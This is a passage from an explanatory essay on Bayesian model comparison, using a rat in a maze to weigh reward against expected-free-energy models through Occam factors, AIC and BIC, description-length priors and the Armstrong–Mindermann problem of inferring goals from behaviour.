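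The two models make different predictions about the third arm, where the rat always finds water. The reward model gives the rat a probability of 0.550 of choosing that arm, and the expected free energy model gives 0.426 if the hidden state is whether there is water. Each time the rat takes the third arm, the odds shift by 0.37 bits towards the reward model. Each time it takes either of the others, they shift by 0.35 bits towards the expected free energy model. If the reward model is true, the odds shift towards it by an average of 0.55 × 0.37 − 0.45 × 0.35, or about 0.045 bits, per trial. At that rate, it takes about 220 trials to cancel the expected free energy model's head start.

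That figure is an average, and the rat's choices vary. After 220 trials the evidence has a standard deviation of about 5 bits, so in roughly one experiment in six the wrong model will still be ahead by 40 to 1 or more. After 440 trials, the reward model should lead by about 1,000 to 1 on average, but the wrong model will still be ahead in about 9% of experiments. The calculation also assumes that each choice is independent of the last, and a rat that tends to repeat its choices provides less evidence per trial.

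### The cost of flexibility

The data can also favour a simple model when the prior does not. MacKay (2003) illustrates this in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor* with the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. One theory is that each number is the previous one plus a fixed whole number. If the starting number and the step were each equally likely to be any whole number from −50 to 50, this theory gives the sequence a probability of 1 in 101², or about 0.0001. A cubic formula with three suitable fractions produces the same four numbers, but it could have produced vastly more sequences, so it gives this one a probability of only 2.5 × 10⁻¹². The data therefore favour the simple theory by about forty million to one.

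The same reasoning applies to the rat's goals. Suppose the rat can distinguish 16 outcomes. One model specifies that it wants water, while another gives each of the 16 outcomes an equal probability of being its goal. If only water fits the rat's behaviour, the flexible model assigns the data one sixteenth of the probability that the water model does, because the other fifteen sixteenths went to goals that don't fit. This is a penalty of 4 bits, which MacKay calls the Occam factor.

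A theorist can't avoid the 4-bit penalty by writing "water" into the model, because naming one of 16 outcomes takes 4 bits of description. The penalty then falls on the prior instead of the likelihood. *Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing* (2020) separates the two by making a model's final probability proportional to the product of its best fit, its Occam factor and its prior. A theorist should not penalise the same choice in both the Occam factor and the prior. Independent evidence about the goal, such as a blood test showing that the rat is dehydrated, may remove the penalty altogether.

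For a continuous parameter, the Occam factor is roughly the width of the plausible range after seeing the data, divided by its width before. Suppose a reward theorist thought that β, which controls how strongly value affects choice, could be anything from 0 to 10. After 200 turns at the original junction, the plausible range is about 0.72 wide, so the factor is 0.072, or 3.8 bits. Four times as many turns would halve the width and add another bit.

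The same reasoning applies to refitting a model after a prediction fails. Suppose the rat takes the certain arm 55% of the time, as the reward model predicts. An inference theorist who estimated a preference of 0.9 at the original junction, with a precision of 1, predicted 43%. If the theorist estimates the preference again in the new maze, the best value is about 0.95, which predicts 49% and cuts the average loss from 0.045 to 0.023 bits per trial. Over 220 trials that recovers about 5 bits. But if there were 16 equally likely values to choose from and only this one fits, specifying it takes 4 bits, so the net gain is about 1 bit. The refit also implies that the rat's preference changed when the third arm opened, because with a preference of 0.95 it would have gone left 86% of the time before.

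Adjusting the precision as well works better. With a precision of 1/8 and odds of 43 million to 1 in favour of water, the model makes the same predictions as before at the original junction. With all three arms open, it predicts that the rat will take the certain arm 53.5% of the time. This recovers nearly all of the 10 bits, while the adjustment adds about 4. But the model predicts this well because information now counts for only an eighth as much, which makes the model almost the same as the reward model.

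### Predicting the next turn or finding the true model

Two standard formulas replace these calculations with a penalty for each adjustable parameter. In both, k is the number of parameters, L is the probability that the best-fitting version of the model gives to the data, n is the number of observations, and a lower score is better:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

The Akaike information criterion (AIC), which Burke and colleagues used to compare models of learning in mice, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) both penalise a model for extra parameters. For two extra parameters and data from 200 trials, the penalty is 4 under AIC and 2 ln 200, or 10.6, under BIC. To offset it, the extra parameters must raise the probability of the data by a factor of about 7.4 under AIC and 200 under BIC. If they raise it by a factor of 50, the larger model scores better under AIC and the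 smaller one scores better under BIC.

AIC and BIC can favour different models because AIC estimates predictive accuracy, while BIC approximates the evidence, which is the probability of the data under the model before anyone fits its parameters. If two models have equal prior probabilities and there are plenty of data, the difference between their BIC scores therefore gives the approximate odds between them.

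BIC is only an approximation because it leaves out the prior range of each parameter. With 200 trials, its penalty is about 3.8 bits per parameter, which happens to match the true penalty for a β that could lie between 0 and 10. If the theorist had allowed values up to 1,000, the true penalty would be about 10.4 bits, but BIC's would still be 3.8.

This example also shows why the model with the highest evidence isn't always the best predictor. Widening the range from 10 to 1,000 makes the evidence a hundred times smaller, but after 200 trials the estimate of β and the predictions are almost the same. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) defends using the evidence to test hypotheses, but warns that it can favour a model that generalises worse.

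So AIC suits predicting the rat's next hundred turns, and BIC is closer to what is needed for comparing hypotheses about the rat itself. The choice matters a great deal for goal-free rules. A rule with four internal states and 52 adjustable numbers has 51 more than the reward model. With 200 trials, its extra penalty is 102 under AIC and 270 under BIC. Even if the rule predicted every turn with certainty, its fit would be only about 206 better than the reward model's on the same scale. It would therefore score worse than the reward model under BIC however well it fitted, but it might score better under AIC.

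At the original junction, the reward model and the inference model each have one parameter and fit equally well, so they get the same score on both criteria, and neither criterion helps us choose between them.

### Is a shorter model more likely to be true?

In 1921, the mathematicians Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed giving simpler equations higher prior probabilities. In *Ockham's Razor*, Sober (2026) notes Karl Popper's objection that simpler theories are often less probable than complex ones. For example, "the rat wants water" can't be more probable than "the rat wants one of these 16 outcomes", because the simpler claim implies the broader one. A simplicity prior makes sense only for hypotheses that exclude each other, such as "water" and "one of the other 15".

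A more serious problem is that a model's length depends on the programming language it is written in. One language might have a short built-in command for minimising expected free energy, and another might have one for maximising reward. The inference model might then be 10 bits shorter than the reward model in the first language and 10 bits longer in the second. Switching from the first language to the second would change the prior odds from 1,024 to 1 in favour of the inference model to 1,024 to 1 against it, a difference equal to the evidence from about 440 trials in the three-armed maze. Ten bits is only slightly more than the 8 bits an ordinary text file uses to store a single letter.

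The usual reply is the invariance theorem. For any two general-purpose languages, the shortest description of some data in one is longer than the shortest description in the other by at most a constant. The constant is the length of a program that translates between them. It doesn't grow with the amount of data, so enough data will outweigh the choice of language. But Grünwald points out that with small samples, the result may still depend on arbitrary details of a language's syntax.

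The theorem helps even less with the two models at the original junction. More data can outweigh the constant only if the models predict the data differently. These two have the same L(D|H) however long the experiment runs, so the choice of language always determines which one is preferred.

No program can find the shortest description of every set of data. When people say one model is 10 bits shorter than another, they are usually comparing the shortest versions anyone has managed to write. In practice, statisticians who use description length restrict how hypotheses can be written so that the lengths can be computed. This works well for choosing between curves of different degrees, but it is less useful for settling whether "reward" or "prediction" should be one of the basic terms.

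### Splitting behaviour into goals and planning

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, raise a problem that would remain even if everyone agreed on a language. They asked whether a machine could work out what people want by watching them. They divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the agent's biases and mistakes.

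Many such pairs produce the same behaviour. Here are five for a thirsty rat that always goes left:

| What the rat wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Water | It takes the turn most likely to lead to water |
| Nothing | It follows a fixed rule that ignores what it wants |
| To do exactly what it does | It picks the act with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid doing what it does | It picks the act with the lowest immediate reward |
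| To avoid water | It takes the turn most likely to lead to what it doesn't want |

Watching the rat in more mazes doesn't rule out any of the five pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, and all five still fit.

They then show that simplicity doesn't rule out the strange pairs. In the simplest pair that fits, a short program can apply the planner to the reward to get the agent's complete behaviour. Another short program can turn that behaviour into any of the three middle pairs in the table, for example by assigning a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. In any reasonable language, these three pairs are therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest one. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes only two minus signs, so a model in which the rat wants to avoid water is about as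 simple as one in which it wants water.

The other half of the argument is a conjecture that the pair people would consider sensible is much more complex than the strange ones. A sensible pair would have to specify exactly how large each bias is, including how much more irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, between cultures and even within one experiment. Despite centuries of trying, nobody has found a simple method for working out people's goals from their behaviour.

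These arguments show that the sensible pair is complex, but not that it's more complex than the alternatives. The strange pairs must contain the agent's complete behaviour, and the shortest way to write it down may be to describe a goal and a planner. Suppose it would take 1,000 bits to list a rat's choices in a thousand mazes, but only 200 bits to describe "it wants water" and a planner that derives all the choices. The pair with the empty reward would then need the same 200 bits to state its fixed rule, plus a few more to ignore the reward, so the sensible pair would be slightly simpler. This small difference matters little, though, because writing the descriptions in another language could remove it.

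Mistakes make the problem harder. The rat may turn right by mistake while seeking water, or because it wants information about the right arm. The observer has to decide how competent the rat is before deciding what it wants.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) describes a method for learning people's biases and rewards together, by assuming that someone plans in the same way across similar tasks. This assumption excludes a planner invented separately for each task, but still allows one who always minimises the negative of the true reward, so the method needs further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as approximately rational behaviour.

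### Evidence from outside the behaviour

Looking inside the animal could help scientists tell these models apart. If a fixed rule produced each response separately, changing one part of that rule should change only a few responses. If the rat has a separate goal, altering the goal should change its choices in every maze without changing its knowledge of the mazes. The dopamine experiments are a step towards this test, since mice came to favour a port after stimulation in one brain region but not another.

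*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that anyone can find goals by inspecting a mechanism. The researchers trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained another classifier to identify a network's task from its raw weights. This classifier failed, and they concluded that goals don't have a distinctive code, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal.

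This is a good reason not to expect to identify thirst from a wiring diagram. But the networks only sorted points into two groups, and they had no planner or changing needs that could have been separate from a goal. Neuroscientists also rarely try to infer a goal from connections alone. They record from an animal as its thirst changes, or interfere with a signal and see what the animal does. Both methods can work even if every rat's wiring is different.

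General knowledge about organisms also helps us choose between models. A rat has a limited brain and little time to choose, so it can't store a separate response for every maze it might enter. If its relatives, such as mice and monkeys, have a brain signal that tracks value, the rat probably inherited something similar. Sober, discussing arguments about whether chimpanzees feel empathy, warns that shared ancestry can make a hypothesis more plausible without making it highly probable.

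Armstrong and Mindermann could accept all this, since their result concerns what an observer can learn from behaviour and simplicity alone. Normative assumptions are also less urgently needed for a rat than for a person, because someone who wants to serve a person's goals has to decide which choices were mistakes, while someone studying how a rat's brain works often doesn't.

### Leaving a reward system out or denying that it exists

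Even if the inference model is simpler, it isn't clear what that implies about the rat. Sober distinguishes two ways to treat B when A is enough to explain something. Under the "razor of silence", we assert A and take no position on B, while under the "razor of denial", we assert that B is false. B. F. Skinner's methodological behaviourism was silent about inner states, whereas Morgan understood his canon as a razor of denial.

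Saying nothing about a mechanism is easy to justify, because removing part of a claim can't make it less probable. Suppose a theorist is 90% confident that a rat has a predictive model of the maze, and thinks that if it does, there is a 50% chance that it also has a separate reward system. The claim that the rat has both then has a probability of 45%, and so does the claim that it has the model but no reward system. The theorist is right not to assert that there is a reward system, but has no reason to deny it.

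Friston and colleagues reported in 2009 that they didn't need reward, value or utility to get the car up the hill. This is a good reason to leave all three out of a model of the car, but it doesn't show that brains lack them. It would also be a mistake for a reward theorist to conclude that a rat has no predictions just because its choices fit a model-free learner.

A theorist needs an assumption about the subject to justify denial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* describes how justifications of Occam's razor have changed, from theology in the early modern period to probability and statistics today. Sober notes that Newton justified his principles of parsimony by appealing to God's creation of the laws of nature. Sober thinks the justification for a plausible appeal to parsimony usually depends on empirical assumptions about the case. In an earlier essay, which Downes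 quotes, he wrote that the razor has "no unconditional and presuppositionless justification".

There is reason to doubt that brains use as few learning signals as possible. Evolution modifies what is already there, and animals often have several systems that do overlapping jobs. The mouse striatum, for example, appears to carry both a signal that tracks value and one that tracks only actions. So although brain tissue uses a lot of energy, natural selection may not have removed a rat's reward system even if predictions could do the same job.

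AIC is also justified only for predicting new data from the same source, such as the same rat at the same junction. A model with a better score may still fail to predict what the rat does when someone opens a third arm of the maze or damages part of its brain.

### What to believe when the models agree

If two models give the same probability to every possible observation, including every brain recording and every result of an intervention, no evidence can change the odds between them. Any greater confidence in one comes entirely from the prior. This applies to a table of rewards and the preference distribution calculated from it, as long as the models are otherwise the same. It is sensible to believe what the two models have in common and use whichever is more convenient, without claiming that the rat has preferences instead of rewards.

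People do reject some hypotheses just because they're more complex. If someone added an undetectable spirit to the reward model, most scientists would ignore the new model, even though it would make the same predictions. They can ignore it because it is the old model plus a part that doesn't affect its predictions. That reason doesn't apply to the choice between the reward table and the preference distribution, because neither is the other with something added.

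If two models' predictions differ even slightly, researchers can look for an experiment that separates them. The number of trials needed depends heavily on the design. If the uncertain arms had water on 95% and 5% of visits, the reward and expected free energy models would differ by only 0.007 bits per trial, and cancelling a 10-bit head start would take about 1,400 trials. A choice between the certain arm and a single arm with water on half of visits would be a better test. The reward model predicts that the rat will take the certain arm 75% of the time, and the expected free energy model predicts 60%. If the reward model is true, about 140 trials would cancel the same 10-bit head start.

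Nobody needs to choose between the models until someone runs the experiment. MacKay points out that a Bayesian predicts by averaging over all the models, weighted by their probabilities. The forecast for that choice is 67.5% if the odds are even, but almost exactly 60% if they are 1,024 to 1 (10 bits) in favour of the inference model. A theorist who relies on a 10-bit advantage should therefore be sure that it reflects more than the language chosen to describe the models.

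Sometimes two models predict the same choices in every maze but differ in mechanism. Observing more of the rat's choices then can't help decide between them, but which mechanism the rat uses is still a factual question. Suppose the less favoured model gives a 90% chance to the result of a brain intervention and the other gives it 10%. Each such result shifts the odds by a factor of 9, so three of them almost cancel a 10-bit head start, and a fourth puts the less favoured model ahead by more than 6 to 1. The results have to be independent, which they may not be if they come from the same laboratory or rely on the same technique. Without such evidence, the theorist can be confident about what the rat will do but should remain undecided about whether its brain contains a separate reward system.
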